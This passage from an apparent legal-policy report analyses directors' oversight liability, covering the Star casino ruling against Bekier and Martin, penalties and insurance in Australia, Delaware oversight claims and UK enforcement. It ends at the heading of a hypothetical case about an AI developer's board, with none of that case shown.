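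Bekier knew much more than he told the board. By its meeting on 26 July 2018, he had read KPMG's full findings and an email describing the conduct in Salon 95. The only information about the room in the directors' papers was a reference to "concerns" in his report from May. Justice Lee held that a reasonable chief executive would have told the board what the email said and recommended suspending business with Suncity until Star had satisfactory information about Chau's background.

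A year later the warnings were stronger. Bekier knew about a visa refusal for Chau, police exclusions involving Suncity, and media allegations about junkets at the rival casino company Crown. When a newspaper asked in August 2019 why Star still dealt with Suncity despite its alleged links to organised crime, he replied, "Why not?" The judge gave this remark little weight, but found that Bekier had again failed to respond properly to what he knew.

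Bekier's third breach concerned the cards. In March 2020 he received a copy of a warning letter that said the transactions had no gambling component. He accepted in evidence that he had known this was false, but he did not ask to see what Star had been telling the bank. Justice Lee treated all three breaches as negligence and made no finding that Bekier had been personally dishonest or had enriched himself.

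Martin's case was worse in some respects. In June 2019 she received a report in which the Hong Kong Jockey Club wrote that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises", but she did not tell the board. When the directors asked for information about the allegations at Crown, a member of her team drafted a paper that discussed Suncity and Chau, and Martin removed that material. Later that year she approved an email to the bank, knowing it was false.

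Martin argued that she reported to the chief executive, who already knew about Suncity, and that she only had a duty to tell the board what it had asked for. The judge rejected these arguments because she owed her duty to Star, had direct access to its chairman, and knew that the directors had not received the information. Her legal training also counted against her, because other people at Star relied on her to notice legal risks.

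However, the judge did not require Martin to stop the company from dealing with Suncity. She had no authority to do that, and a general counsel does not ordinarily have a duty to recommend a business decision. Her duty was to make sure the board knew the facts. This part of the ruling is useful for oversight generally, because the people who first learn about a serious danger often lack the authority to decide what to do about it.

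### Why the non-executive directors were cleared

ASIC's case against the non-executives focused on two resolutions that they approved by circulating papers, without a meeting. In November 2017 and February 2018 they agreed to raise the credit limits of two junket operators, Sixin Qin and Chau. ASIC argued that they should have used these decisions to check whether Star ought to be doing business with either man. Justice Lee thought it reasonable for them to consider only whether the operators could repay. Both were long-standing customers, and a reasonable director would have assumed that management was still checking their backgrounds and would report any serious problem.

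The directors also had some reason to trust Star's controls. In December 2016 they received an independent report, commissioned by the casino regulator, which found that Star had adequate systems for dealing with money laundering by junkets. The federal agency responsible for preventing money laundering completed a favourable review in 2017. KPMG's criticisms came only after the directors had approved both resolutions.

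Some warnings reached the directors. The December 2017 board pack contained a background report on Qin, which said that Chinese authorities had reportedly detained him in 2012 over alleged money laundering. But the report was in an appendix to one paper in the 235-page pack, and that paper did not draw attention to it. In 2019 a long board paper contained a subtle reference to compliance "concerns" in Salon 95, while other papers were misleading about the risks there. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* attributes ASIC's defeat to the gap between what the directors were told and what they should have discovered for themselves.

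The judge thought that these papers did not give the directors enough reason to stop relying on management, and that ASIC was reading them with hindsight. By the trial, a court in Macau had sent Chau to prison, and a public inquiry had examined Star's failures in detail. The directors had none of this information when they raised his credit limit.

ASIC argued in stages that a reasonable director would have asked questions, learned more from the answers, and then acted on what they had learned. Justice Lee rejected this argument because the information the directors would have received cannot show that they should have asked for it, and they could not be in breach for failing to act on facts they did not have. His logic is sound, and it means that damaging facts in the company's files do not help ASIC's case against a board unless the directors had an earlier reason to look for them.

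ASIC made its task harder by suing the executives and the board together. It alleged that Bekier and Martin had kept the board poorly informed, and that the non-executives should have acted on the information they had. Stronger evidence that management had withheld information made it easier for the non-executives to argue that they had reasonably relied on management. The judge also drew no adverse inference from the seven non-executives' decision not to testify. Ashurst suggests that directors in a similar position may do best by saying nothing and making ASIC prove its case from the documents.

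Justice Lee cleared the directors but emphasised that he was deciding only the case ASIC had brought, and was not endorsing how the board had worked. He wrote in the penalty judgment that, with one limited exception, all the directors had failed to pursue questions as rigorously as one might expect at such a risky business. The exception was Richard Sheppard, who had questioned how Star assessed the operators' credit.

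ASIC decided not to appeal against the dismissal of its claims against the seven. Bekier and Martin filed appeals on 14 July 2026. Martin is challenging the findings that she breached her duties (Neilson, 2026, *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties*). In August she obtained an order suspending payment of her penalty until the court decides her appeal (Mondaq, *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*). No decision in either appeal had been reported by early December 2026, so the findings against the two executives may still change.

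### Carelessness and the uninformed board

The Star ruling shows that a carelessness standard still protects directors whom management kept uninformed, even at a business with obvious criminal risks. The non-executive directors won because the executives had mostly not passed on the information that would have required them to act. Managers who hide bad news from a board may therefore also protect its directors from liability.

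Courts have good reason not to expect non-executive directors to distrust every report from managers. These directors usually work part-time and cannot check everything they are told. If they tried, they would repeat much of management's work and might still miss a well-hidden problem. Blaming them for not acting on information they never had could also shift some responsibility away from the people who concealed it.

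But the result gives directors less incentive to look for trouble than the judge's description of their duty suggests. He expected an "enquiring mind", yet found no breach by a board whose minutes showed little sign of one. Delaware law has a similar problem, which *Marchand* only partly solves. Star's board would probably have survived a claim like the one in *Marchand* because it had an audit committee and received reports on money laundering.

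The Australian route made a clear difference for the executives. A shareholder suing over Star in Delaware could easily have lost the claims against the executives once the claims against the directors failed, as happened at McDonald's. ASIC did not need the board's permission to sue, so its case against Bekier and Martin could succeed even though the non-executive directors had done nothing unlawful.

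ASIC might do better against another board if it challenged the reporting system directly. It could argue that a reasonable board would have required managers to report every serious incident of a certain kind, instead of arguing that directors should have noticed a line in an appendix. Directors would find it harder to reply that nobody had told them, because arranging to be told is part of their core duty. But ASIC would have to show why the existing system was inadequate, based on what the directors could have known at the time. Star's board, for example, could have pointed to two favourable outside reviews.

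## What directors pay when a case succeeds

All four Star executives who breached section 180, whether they settled or went to trial, received a civil penalty and a ban from managing companies. Boeing's directors settled the shareholders' suit over the 737 Max for roughly $240 million, and their insurers paid. The size of a sanction is therefore a poor guide to what a director loses, which also depends on who else may lawfully pay.

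### Penalties, bans and compensation in Australia

Once a judge has declared a breach of section 180, ASIC can ask for a civil penalty if the breach was serious or materially harmed the company's interests. According to ASIC's *Fines and penalties*, the maximum for an individual is 5,000 penalty units or three times what the person gained or avoided losing through the breach, whichever is greater. The government adjusts the value of a penalty unit from time to time. It has been A$364 since 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026), so 5,000 units now come to A$1.82 million for each breach.

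Before 13 March 2019, the maximum penalty was A$200,000. Parliament raised it after a government inquiry into the financial system found that Australian penalties were low by international standards and unlikely to deter large firms, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 62*. Courts often imposed much less than the old maximum. In the James Hardie case, which concerned a misleading announcement about money for asbestos victims, appeal judges cut the non-executive directors' penalties from A$30,000 to A$25,000 or A$20,000.

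Besides the maximum penalty, the judge must consider the nature and extent of the breach, any loss it caused, the circumstances, and whether the director has done something similar before. The aim is deterrence, so the penalty should be no higher than is reasonably necessary to deter the director and others in similar positions.

Disqualification has separate rules. The Federal Court of Australia explained in a 2007 case that a court can ban a person under section 206C if it has declared a breach of a civil-penalty provision and is satisfied that a ban is justified. Section 206E covers an officer's own repeated breaches, as well as repeated breaches by a company when the officer failed each time to take reasonable steps to prevent them. The court chooses the length of the ban, which can be for life. The main aim is to protect the public from people who misuse companies or run them badly,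 although judges also consider deterrence.

A court can also order a director to compensate the company for loss caused by the breach. Compensation has no fixed maximum, so after a large disaster it could be far more than any penalty. But the claimant has to prove that the director's breach caused the loss. ASIC did not obtain compensation orders in the Star case.

### The orders against Star's executives

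The Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment covers all four executives.

| Executive | Penalty ASIC sought | Penalty ordered | Ban | Payment towards ASIC's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier | A$1.3 million | A$700,000 | Six years | 45%, jointly with Martin |
| Paula Martin | A$1.1 million | A$400,000 | Seven years | 45%, jointly with Bekier |
| Gregory Hawkins | Agreed with him | A$180,000 | 18 months | A$65,000 |
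| Harry Theodore | Agreed with him | A$60,000 | Nine months | None |

Bekier and Martin's conduct began before the 2019 increase in maximum penalties and continued after it. Each faced a maximum of A$200,000 for one breach and A$1.05 million for each of two later ones, a total of A$2.3 million. Bekier's penalty was about 30% of that total and Martin's about 17%. They share liability for the 45% of costs, and ASIC can collect that full 45% from either of them.

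Justice Lee would have imposed higher penalties if ASIC had not already settled with Hawkins and Theodore. He called those settlements "objectively generous", especially because the two men had admitted their breaches late. Defendants who admit fault and save the public the cost of a trial can expect better treatment, but he thought a very large difference between executives who had done comparable things would be unfair. If a regulator settles on lenient terms with one executive, the court may therefore impose lower penalties on the others. Martin's ban was longer than Bekier's partly because she did not oppose the seven years ASIC asked for, whereas he argued for 18 months.

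Penalties this large have usually followed worse conduct than negligence, according to *ASIC v Bekier*, a law firm note by Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues (2026). Courts have imposed heavier penalties in other cases. In 2023, for example, the former chief executive of the technology company GetSwift received a A$2 million penalty and a 15-year ban, according to Clayton Utz.

Much of the damage to the two executives came before the court made any order. In the four years after Bekier resigned from Star, he had a six-month advisory job, an unpaid role at a Swiss company and about 20 days of paid consulting. Recruiters told him that ASIC's case had ended his chances of a senior job anywhere in the world. Justice Lee accepted that Bekier's career running public companies was effectively over, and treated this as a reason for a shorter ban than the eight years ASIC wanted.

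### What a company or insurer may cover

An Australian company cannot legally reimburse a director for a civil penalty under the Corporations Act. Corrs' *Directors and officers insurance lessons arising from ASIC v Bekier* explains that this applies even if the company has promised to do so in a contract. Lavan's *Indemnities for directors* adds that the company also cannot cover compensation orders, or the director's legal costs if ASIC proves its case. If the director wins, the company can pay those costs, as Star could for its seven non-executive directors.

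The rules on insurance are looser. Gerber, Erfurt and colleagues (2026), in *ASIC v Bekier*, a note on insurance by lawyers at Clayton Utz, explain that the Act forbids insurance for wilful breaches of duty and for misuse of a director's position or information. Insurers may cover penalties and compensation for carelessness. Insurance may therefore have covered Bekier's A$700,000 penalty, depending on the terms of his policy. Other law could also matter, because under section 199C of the *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001) these provisions do not authorise anything that would otherwise be unlawful.

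Justice Lee did not know who would pay the penalties. He had limited evidence that Star's executives had insurance, and neither Bekier nor Martin argued that the case had ruined them financially. He wrote that he had long wondered why defendants so rarely give courts this information. He did not suggest that insured directors should pay more. But a penalty set high enough to deter will deter less than the judge intended if an insurer pays it.

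Legal costs may well be a greater financial danger than the penalty. The defendants in the Star case had six separate legal teams for a 22-day trial and a two-day penalty hearing, and Gerber and colleagues think each team probably cost many millions of dollars. An insurer can pay for the defence and for the share of ASIC's costs that the court orders a director to pay, but the director must serve any ban personally.

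### Who paid for the Boeing settlement

Boeing's insurers paid the company $237.5 million in the settlement. Hill and Shapira take the lawyers' award from the D&O Diary's list of large settlements. After that award, Boeing would have been left with about $200 million. Boeing had also bought the insurance, so its shareholders had indirectly paid for the policy that compensated their company.

*Rewarding Outside Directors* (Hamdani and Kraakman, 2006) describes several protections that make this result normal in the United States. Exculpation clauses remove damages for carelessness. Companies can reimburse directors for many of their legal expenses and buy insurance for most of the rest. Delaware does not let a company reimburse its directors for a settlement in a derivative suit, since the company would be paying itself, but it lets the company insure them against one. Finally, nearly all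 suits that survive dismissal end in settlement.

Insurance gives both sides a strong reason to settle. Directors' policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only once a court has made a final finding of it. If shareholders proved bad faith at trial, the insurer might refuse to pay. The shareholders would then have to collect a huge judgment from directors who could afford only a fraction of it and would face bankruptcy. A settlement within the policy's limit gives the company some money, pays the shareholders' lawyers and protects the directors' savings.

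Hamdani and Kraakman cite a study of several countries by Black and colleagues, which found that non-executive directors very rarely paid anything themselves for failing to monitor management. Exceptions include the non-executive directors of Enron and WorldCom, who agreed to pay substantial amounts after the accounting frauds there, though these were suits that investors brought over their own losses.

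### A worked comparison

A simple example shows how much these differences could matter to a non-executive director who is deciding whether to take a warning seriously. Assume that:

- she earns $250,000 a year from her board seat, which Armour, Gordon and Min, in *Directors’ Rewards*, give as typical for a large American company, based on a 2016 survey;
- a six-year ban costs her six years of that pay, and she finds no other income to replace it;
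- one Australian dollar is worth 70 US cents, so a A$700,000 penalty costs her $490,000;
- insurers pay the whole of a $240 million settlement and all legal costs, but none of the penalty.

A director's expected loss is the amount she would lose if caught, multiplied by the probability of being caught. The probabilities of 1% and 10% below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Sanction | Loss if caught | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 10% |
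|---|---|---|---|
| Insured $240 million settlement | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Uninsured A$700,000 penalty | $490,000 | $4,900 | $49,000 |
| Six-year ban | $1,500,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Penalty and ban together | $1,990,000 | $19,900 | $199,000 |

The settlement is hundreds of times larger than the penalty but costs the director nothing. The ban accounts for about three-quarters of her loss under the Australian sanctions, so she would still bear most of that loss even if an insurer paid the penalty.

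At a 1% chance of being caught, however, the expected cost to her of the penalty and ban together is less than a month's pay. If ignoring the warning raised the value of her shares by $50,000, she would come out ahead at 1%, break even at about 2.5% and lose money at 10%. At 1%, doubling the penalty would add only $4,900 to her expected loss, while doubling the chance of being caught would add $19,900. A regulator with limited money might therefore do better to bring more cases than to seek higher penalties.

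The example leaves out that a director whose company settles may lose other board seats, and that her shares will probably have fallen after the disaster. Armour and colleagues cite a study of directors elected in the mid-1990s, in which a fairly ordinary change in the company's share performance moved a director's expected wealth by about $285,000. But directors suffer the loss on their shares under either system, and a director may still think the risk worth taking if a successful product would push the shares up.

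The example probably overstates the effect of a ban on someone whose career has already collapsed, as Bekier's had. A retired director with little interest in further board work would also lose less. But a chief executive in mid-career could lose many times $250,000 a year.

### Why later sanctions deter catastrophe poorly

Suppose a company worth $200 billion could eliminate a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the public would benefit if the company spent up to that amount on prevention. But the company can lose only the $200 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $2 billion, and shareholders interested only in their money would object to spending more. The director in the earlier example would have an expected loss of $19,900, even if the penalty and ban were certain to follow the disaster.

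Larger fines cannot solve this problem once the company has no money left to pay them. Armour and colleagues point out that very large fines also hurt shareholders and creditors who could do little to prevent the misconduct, and may destroy jobs or a useful business. The classic answer is to prosecute individuals, but knowledge in a big company is usually spread among so many people that it is hard to prove what any one senior manager knew.

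Damages suits become less useful as the disaster gets worse. If the company goes bankrupt, a trustee or liquidator normally takes over its claims against the directors, and can recover only what the insurers and directors can pay. ASIC can still seek penalties and bans, as it did against the directors of Storm Financial after the firm had failed. But a catastrophe that killed much of the population, or stopped the courts from working, could leave nobody to bring or decide a case. Directors would have a personal reason to avoid such an event, but only if they believed it could happen.

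Delay weakens the threat further. Bekier's first breaches were in 2018, and the court penalised him in 2026. A director who expects to retire in a few years may not worry much about a ban that would start after retirement.

Sanctions for near misses avoid some of these problems, because the company, its directors and the courts still exist after a near miss. ASIC can seek such sanctions, but it has to find out about the near miss first, and the company may have strong reasons not to disclose it.

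### Putting directors' pay at risk

Armour and colleagues want directors to forfeit some of their pay after a serious compliance failure. About 60% of a typical director's pay in the 2016 survey was in company stock, which would be $150,000 a year for the director in the example. After eight years she would have received stock worth $1.2 million when granted, more than twice the penalty she faced.

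Armour and colleagues argue that taking back directors' stock would correct a bias that stock pay creates. Directors paid in stock benefit when profits rise, so they have less reason to question a profitable practice that breaks the law. Hamdani and Kraakman add that a director may avoid looking for problems if finding one would reduce the share price. Taking back stock would make directors lose more when an illegal practice comes to light. They would not risk their houses or other savings, so Armour and colleagues think few people would refuse to serve.

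Lawmakers could require such forfeiture, courts could develop it through oversight cases, or companies could agree to it when settling with prosecutors or shareholders. Armour and colleagues prefer company bylaws that set out a private procedure for deciding how much each director should lose. Bylaws would be quicker to adopt than legislation, but shareholders could not force them on a company such as Meta, where one person controls the votes. Forfeiture would also need to be uninsurable, or directors could pass the loss to an insurer.

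A more basic weakness of the proposal is that if a disaster destroys the company, its shares become worthless and there is nothing left to take back. A company could reduce this problem by holding part of directors' pay in cash for several years, out of creditors' reach, and making directors forfeit it if they ignored serious warnings, even if no disaster followed. The amount would still be tiny compared with the possible harm, but it would give directors a reason to act before a disaster happened.

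Hamdani and Kraakman would rely on rewards instead. After someone uncovered wrongdoing by management, an assessor would examine what each director had done and pay those who had been vigilant. If a decision was mistaken, a careful director would lose a bonus rather than her savings and reputation, so courts could be less cautious. They also consider rewarding directors who resign in protest. Someone would have to fund the rewards, however, and a company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not do so unless it had set the money aside. Directors might also be tempted to let a small problem grow so that they could be seen dealing with it.

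Hamdani and Kraakman favour rewards because they are concerned about over-deterrence. Like defenders of Delaware's bad-faith standard, they worry that judges will be influenced by hindsight, that companies will lose good directors, and that boards will become too cautious. The Star case gives this concern some support. The seven non-executives were defendants for more than three years before the court cleared them, and a careful person considering a seat on a risky company's board would take that into account.

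But shareholders can spread their risk across many companies, while the public has no such protection against a catastrophe. Some caution that looks excessive to shareholders may therefore be worthwhile when a company's product could kill many people, provided the board directs the extra effort at reducing the danger rather than avoiding blame.

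## Which cases get brought, and how often they succeed

A director deciding how to respond to a warning has to consider how likely she is to be sued, as well as what she would lose if the case succeeded. Studies of Australian cases suggest that ASIC sued few directors but usually won, at least until recently. In Delaware, judges routinely dismissed oversight claims before 2019 but have let several proceed since. British directors owe a similar duty, but hardly anyone sues them for breaching it.

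### ASIC's record in court

*The Policy and Practice of Enforcement of Directors' Duties by Statutory Agencies* (Hedges, Bird and colleagues, 2017) collects the directors' duties cases that ASIC or the federal prosecutor took to a final court decision between 2005 and 2014. ASIC's civil cases produced 27 such decisions. Judges found a breach in 24 and held 72 of the 78 defendants liable. Eighteen of the 27 decisions involved a breach of section 180, the duty of care, which is fewer than two a year in a country with about 2.4 million registered companies.

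Criminal cases were more common, and prosecutors won 63 of the 72 they brought, mostly against people who had dishonestly misused their position. Supporters of civil penalties had expected them to be quicker and easier to obtain than convictions. Hedges and Ramsay, summarising their research on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog (2016), found only a small difference in either speed or ease. In the higher courts, civil cases ended on average 6.9 years after the first breach, and criminal cases 7.9 years.

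ASIC also banned at least 191 people over breaches of directors' duties during the decade, using a power that does not require a court order. This power is mainly for people who have been officers of two or more failed companies within seven years, so it would be of little use against the board of a thriving company that took dangerous risks.

ASIC's success rate was similar over a longer period. *An Analysis of the Enforcement of the Statutory Duty of Care* (Ramsay and Saunders, 2019) covers all the cases ASIC brought for breach of the duty of care from 1993 to 2017. ASIC established a breach in 83% of them, and the main penalty it sought was disqualification. Because ASIC had won in such varied situations, Ramsay and Saunders concluded that it had significantly affected the standards expected of directors.

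Private plaintiffs are more active in Australia than the contrast with Delaware might suggest. In a 2015 study, Jenifer Varzaly identified 112 private court cases about directors' duties between 2001 and April 2013. Hedges and colleagues compared these with 99 public cases they had identified over ten years and concluded that public bodies bring about half of all cases. However, Hill and Shapira, who also draw on Varzaly's study, report that ASIC is the dominant enforcer for public companies. Private cases are more likely to concern disloyalty, while ASIC concentrates on carelessness and on directors who let an insolvent company run up debts.

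Directors of listed Australian companies are rarely sued in investors' class actions. *The Duality of Disclosure Law Enforcement in Australia* (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2020) estimates that a listed company has a 0.22% chance each year of facing a class action over its disclosures to the market, and a 0.04% chance (one in 2,500) of facing one in which a director is also sued.

Varzaly's thesis, *The Enforcement of Directors' Duties and Disclosure Laws in Australia*, describes the whole system as "moderately effective". It finds that enforcement deters reasonably well where directors themselves are the targets, but that the listed-company cases did not achieve the aim of compensation.

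### Recent defeats

ASIC has had much less success recently. *Oversight* (2026), a digest of notable litigation against directors by the law firm Mallesons, covers five cases in which ASIC alleged carelessness and a court ruled on liability or penalty in 2025 or early 2026.

| Company | What ASIC's case was about | People accused of carelessness | Found in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Money-laundering risks and misuse of bank cards | 11 | 4 |
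| iSignthis | Disclosures to the stock exchange | 1 | 1 |
| TerraCom | Public statements about a whistleblower's allegations | 4 | 0 |
| Freedom Insurance | Rewards for sales agents | 1 | 0 |
| Nuix | Revenue forecasts | 5 | 0 |

Judges found five of these 22 people in breach, and two of the five had admitted it before trial. That is a far lower rate than 72 out of 78, though the sample is small and the digest is not a complete count.

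ASIC lost its case against Keith Cohen, the chief executive of Freedom Insurance. The company had offered its best sales agents a Vespa scooter or a holiday in Bali, and ASIC argued that Cohen should have stopped it from breaking a ban on certain incentives. The judge found that ASIC had not proved the rewards were unlawful. Cohen had also relied on advice from the company's general counsel, and ASIC offered no evidence of what a reasonable person in his position would have done instead.

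Most of this work concerns what companies tell investors. The iSignthis, TerraCom and Nuix cases were about this, and so were three of the five new ASIC civil cases against directors that Mallesons lists. None of the ten cases was about physical danger. When people die at work, safety regulators and public prosecutors pursue the directors under other laws. In 2025, for example, a court fined one director A$300,000 after a fatal crane accident, and another court convicted the directors of an indoor climbing gym after overdue maintenance led to a fatal fall. ASIC would therefore have little recent experience to draw on if it sued a board over a dangerous technology.

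### How selection and settlement affect the figures

ASIC chooses which cases to bring, so a high success rate may reflect caution more than skill or favourable law. An Australian Senate committee observed in its 2014 inquiry into the regulator that a very high rate could suggest a "risk averse or even timid agency" that sued only when it was extremely confident of winning. A success rate also does not show how often the regulator sued major companies rather than people with little money to defend themselves.

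Hedges and colleagues left out cases that ASIC settled or dropped before a final decision. The success rate of 24 out of 27 therefore overstates ASIC's chances if it tended to drop weak cases, and understates them if defendants who were likely to lose tended to settle.

The success rate depends little on how the cases are counted. The litigation over James Hardie's misleading asbestos announcement accounts for three of the 24 successes, because different defendants took their appeals to different levels. Counting it once would leave 22 successes out of 25, which is almost the same rate. The case against the mining company Fortescue counts as a single defeat for the regulator, although the company's chief executive, Andrew Forrest, won at trial, lost on appeal and then won in the High Court.

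These civil cases mostly involved substantial businesses. Hedges and colleagues analysed the penalties for 27 defendants, of whom 18 came from listed companies and four from a formerly listed one. The other five worked in complex corporate groups.

Non-executive directors are harder to win against, and ASIC's record against them rests on a few large cases. It won against seven at James Hardie and six at Centro. In both cases, the directors had approved a document containing serious errors, so ASIC could point to something they had done. Neither win shows that ASIC could succeed against a board that had never asked about a danger, and at Star it lost against all seven non-executives. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *ASIC suffers two major setbacks*, ASIC also failed in nearly all its proceedings against directors and officers of AWB, a wheat exporter that became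 the subject of a royal commission. One minor success was a ruling that Trevor Flugge, AWB's former chairman, had breached his duty of care.

A regulator that wins most of its cases may still deter few people if it rarely sues. In the Hedges study, civil and criminal cases together led to findings against about 14 people a year. The median civil penalty for a single breach was A$25,000, an eighth of the maximum at the time. Jasper Hedges said in AICD's *Enforcement of directors' duties in Australia* that this level of enforcement might not be enough to deter misconduct.

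### Delaware's surviving claims

In the 1996 Caremark opinion, Chancellor Allen called an oversight claim possibly "the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff hoping to win. By 2023, enough of these claims had survived that the legal scholar Ann Lipton titled a blog post "Possibly the Easiest Theory in Corporation Law".

Hill and Shapira name at least seven oversight claims that judges have allowed to proceed since the middle of 2019:

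- Blue Bell, over listeria in ice cream;
- Clovis Oncology, over a cancer drug trial;
- Kandi Technologies, over financial reporting;
- AmerisourceBergen, over the safety of cancer drugs;
- Boeing, over the 737 Max;
- Walmart, over opioids;
- Facebook, over users' privacy.

Seven is a minimum, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of claims judges dismissed in the same period. Those dismissed include the SolarWinds claim and the one over Boeing's door plug. More dismissals may follow because the 2025 amendments make it harder for shareholders to obtain the internal messages that helped some earlier plaintiffs.

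Surviving dismissal in Delaware is also a smaller success than an ASIC victory, because the judge has not yet tested the evidence. Hill and Shapira cite one study that found only five final verdicts in five years after full trials of derivative suits and class actions. Another found only 13 instances in 25 years of outside directors of American public companies paying anything themselves.

Still, five of the seven Delaware claims concerned food, medicines or aircraft. Shareholders' lawyers have more recent experience than ASIC in suing boards over products that can kill people, even though Delaware's standard of fault is much harder to meet.

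### A similar duty with almost no enforcement in the United Kingdom

British company law looks stricter than Delaware's. According to Hill and Shapira, British courts hold directors to a standard close to ordinary negligence. Companies cannot adopt exculpation clauses, and the law has no formal business judgment rule. Directors must also consider the interests of a range of people besides shareholders.

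British directors are less likely than American or Australian ones to be sued over poor oversight. No British regulator has ASIC's job of enforcing directors' general duties. Keay and Welsh, who compared the British and Australian systems, note that the UK relies heavily on private enforcement through derivative suits. But any damages from these suits go to the company, and a shareholder who loses normally has to pay the other side's legal costs. Hill and Shapira quote an estimate that private enforcement is "close to zero". They also cite the legal scholar Joan Loughrey's complaint that directors faced no legal repercussions after the 2008 financial crisis, even though it was relatively easy to trace blame to board policies.

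ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned shares in the oil company Shell, was one of the few to try. In *ClientEarth v Shell* (2023), it argued that Shell's directors had breached their duties by failing in several ways to oversee the risks of climate change. The High Court ruled for the directors, reasoning that shareholders should hold them to account on such matters at the annual meeting, not in court.

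ClientEarth was motivated by the wider harm from climate change rather than by a lawyer's share of any damages. The ruling is discouraging for campaign groups that might bring similar cases over catastrophic risk. Leaving the matter to the annual meeting lets the majority of shareholders decide, and they may be profiting from the risk. In Australia, regulators and prominent commentators have suggested that directors who ignore foreseeable climate risks to their company could breach their duty of care. ASIC could bring such a case without any shareholder's support, but it would still have to show a risk of harm to the company.

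Britain has other ways to influence directors. Under its corporate governance code, boards should promote a healthy culture, and a special regime for financial firms makes named managers responsible for particular areas. Officials can also ask a court to disqualify a director for "unfit conduct", but the legal standard is very hard to meet, and Hill and Shapira report that disqualification is rarely a threat to non-executives or directors of listed companies.

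The strongest pressure probably comes from large investors, who can sell their shares or push out executives. But research on reputational damage suggests that markets punish companies much more for harming investors than for harming outsiders, for example through pollution. One exception came in 2020, when the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed two 46,000-year-old Aboriginal heritage sites, and a campaign by Australian pension funds and foreign investors forced out its chief executive. Hill and Shapira doubt that investors would act as consistently over less visible harm, and they consider the Australian model more promising than the British one for misconduct that puts profit ahead of safety.

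### What shareholders' lawyers look for

Lawyers who bring shareholder suits in Delaware choose cases by what they expect to earn. Those in the first Boeing case received about a sixth of the settlement. At the same rate, a near miss that cost the company nothing would earn them nothing, however many people it could have killed. The lawyers need evidence of bad faith, a large loss to the company, and defendants or insurers who can pay. They therefore have little reason to sue a reckless board if other people, rather than the company, have so far borne the losses.

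Lawyers' incentives can also distort how a case ends. Hill and Shapira acknowledge that they may settle early and confidentially, on terms that make it hard to tell which directors were at fault. Judges can reduce this problem by awarding high fees only to lawyers whose investigations produce new information about the directors.

Private suits are not a full substitute for a regulator, because shareholders' lawyers often build on evidence from earlier regulatory cases. Without the regulator's investigation, the lawyers might not know there was anything to sue over.

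One advantage of private enforcement is that nobody controls it centrally. If a company persuades one law firm to drop a case, another shareholder may hire a different firm. When only a regulator can sue, no case is brought if it decides not to.

### What regulators look for, and how companies influence them

Regulators can pursue harms that no shareholder would pay a lawyer to pursue. But they have limited budgets and answer to governments, and they tend to seek quick results. Hill and Shapira cite research suggesting that regulators usually prefer bringing new cases to checking whether companies have kept the promises they made in old settlements. A company that keeps offending may therefore face a series of separate settlements without anyone asking why its board allowed the offences to continue.

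Settling with the company is also easier than proving what its leaders knew. The agency can announce a large fine, and the leaders avoid personal liability. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of users. Facebook's shareholders alleged that the company had agreed to a much larger fine in return for sparing Mark Zuckerberg personal liability.

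If Facebook made a deal with the agency to protect its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, its shareholders paid for that protection. The deal would also have suited an agency that wanted the largest possible fine. Shareholders brought an oversight claim against Zuckerberg and other directors, and a Delaware judge refused to dismiss it, but that ruling did not establish that there was a deal.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, is a more serious danger. Hill and Shapira write that Walmart, their example, quashed an indictment over its opioid sales by using all its influence in Washington, including by hiring former senior Justice Department officials to run internal investigations. Walmart could not stop its shareholders in the same way. Their oversight claim survived a motion to dismiss, and the case settled for $123 million.

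The Walmart settlement is good evidence that private suits can continue after a public case has stalled. It is weaker evidence that these suits protect the public, because the money went to Walmart rather than to people harmed by opioids.

Neither American agency has the specific job of enforcing directors' duties, so the risk of leniency may be lower than these examples suggest for a regulator like ASIC, which regularly sues individuals. But a specialist regulator deals with the same large companies every year, and those companies have good reason to seek its favour.

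### ASIC's settlements before 2019

ASIC has also been criticised for being too willing to negotiate. Hill and Shapira note that, before Kenneth Hayne's royal commission into banking reported in February 2019, there were complaints about ASIC's heavy reliance on settlements. Comino (2021), in *‘Corporate Culture’ Is the ‘New Black’*, writes that regulators' perceived failure to prosecute companies and directors had weakened public confidence in the financial sector and the regulators.

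The commission heard from 130 witnesses and reviewed more than 10,000 public submissions. It blamed most of the misconduct on poor culture, particularly greed and the pursuit of short-term profit. A Senate inquiry had called for a royal commission in 2014, but the government resisted until late 2017. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister at the time, later called the refusal a "political mistake".

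The criticism applies less clearly to directors' duties than to ASIC's treatment of the banks. ASIC can accept an enforceable undertaking, a negotiated promise that a court can enforce. Hedges and colleagues found only eight undertakings between 2005 and 2014 that were expressly based, at least in part, on a director's breach of duty. All eight restricted the director's future work, for between 18 months and life. But their study did not cover court cases that ASIC settled, so it cannot show how often directors avoided a judgment by settling.

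The Hayne commission urged ASIC to begin by asking whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach, an approach that became known as "why not litigate?" Parliament raised the maximum penalties in March 2019. ASIC also placed staff inside the major banks from October 2018 to February 2020. This gave it a closer view of how they worked, though such regular contact could make a regulator more sympathetic to the companies it watches.

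Hill and Shapira find that ASIC has since chosen cases that send a strong deterrent message and emphasise the public purpose of directors' duties. It has also brought more stepping-stone cases. This ambition may help explain its recent defeats, because harder cases are more likely to fail. Some losses are worth accepting if they clarify the law or make boards more careful. But ASIC usually has to pay a large part of the winning directors' costs, and a government unhappy with a series of expensive defeats could press it to return to safer cases.

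## A worked case: an AI developer's board that ignores safety warnings

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's directors neglected a catastrophic risk. This section therefore uses an invented company to show how civil penalty proceedings and shareholder suits would each handle such a case, and which facts would matter most.

### The company and the warning

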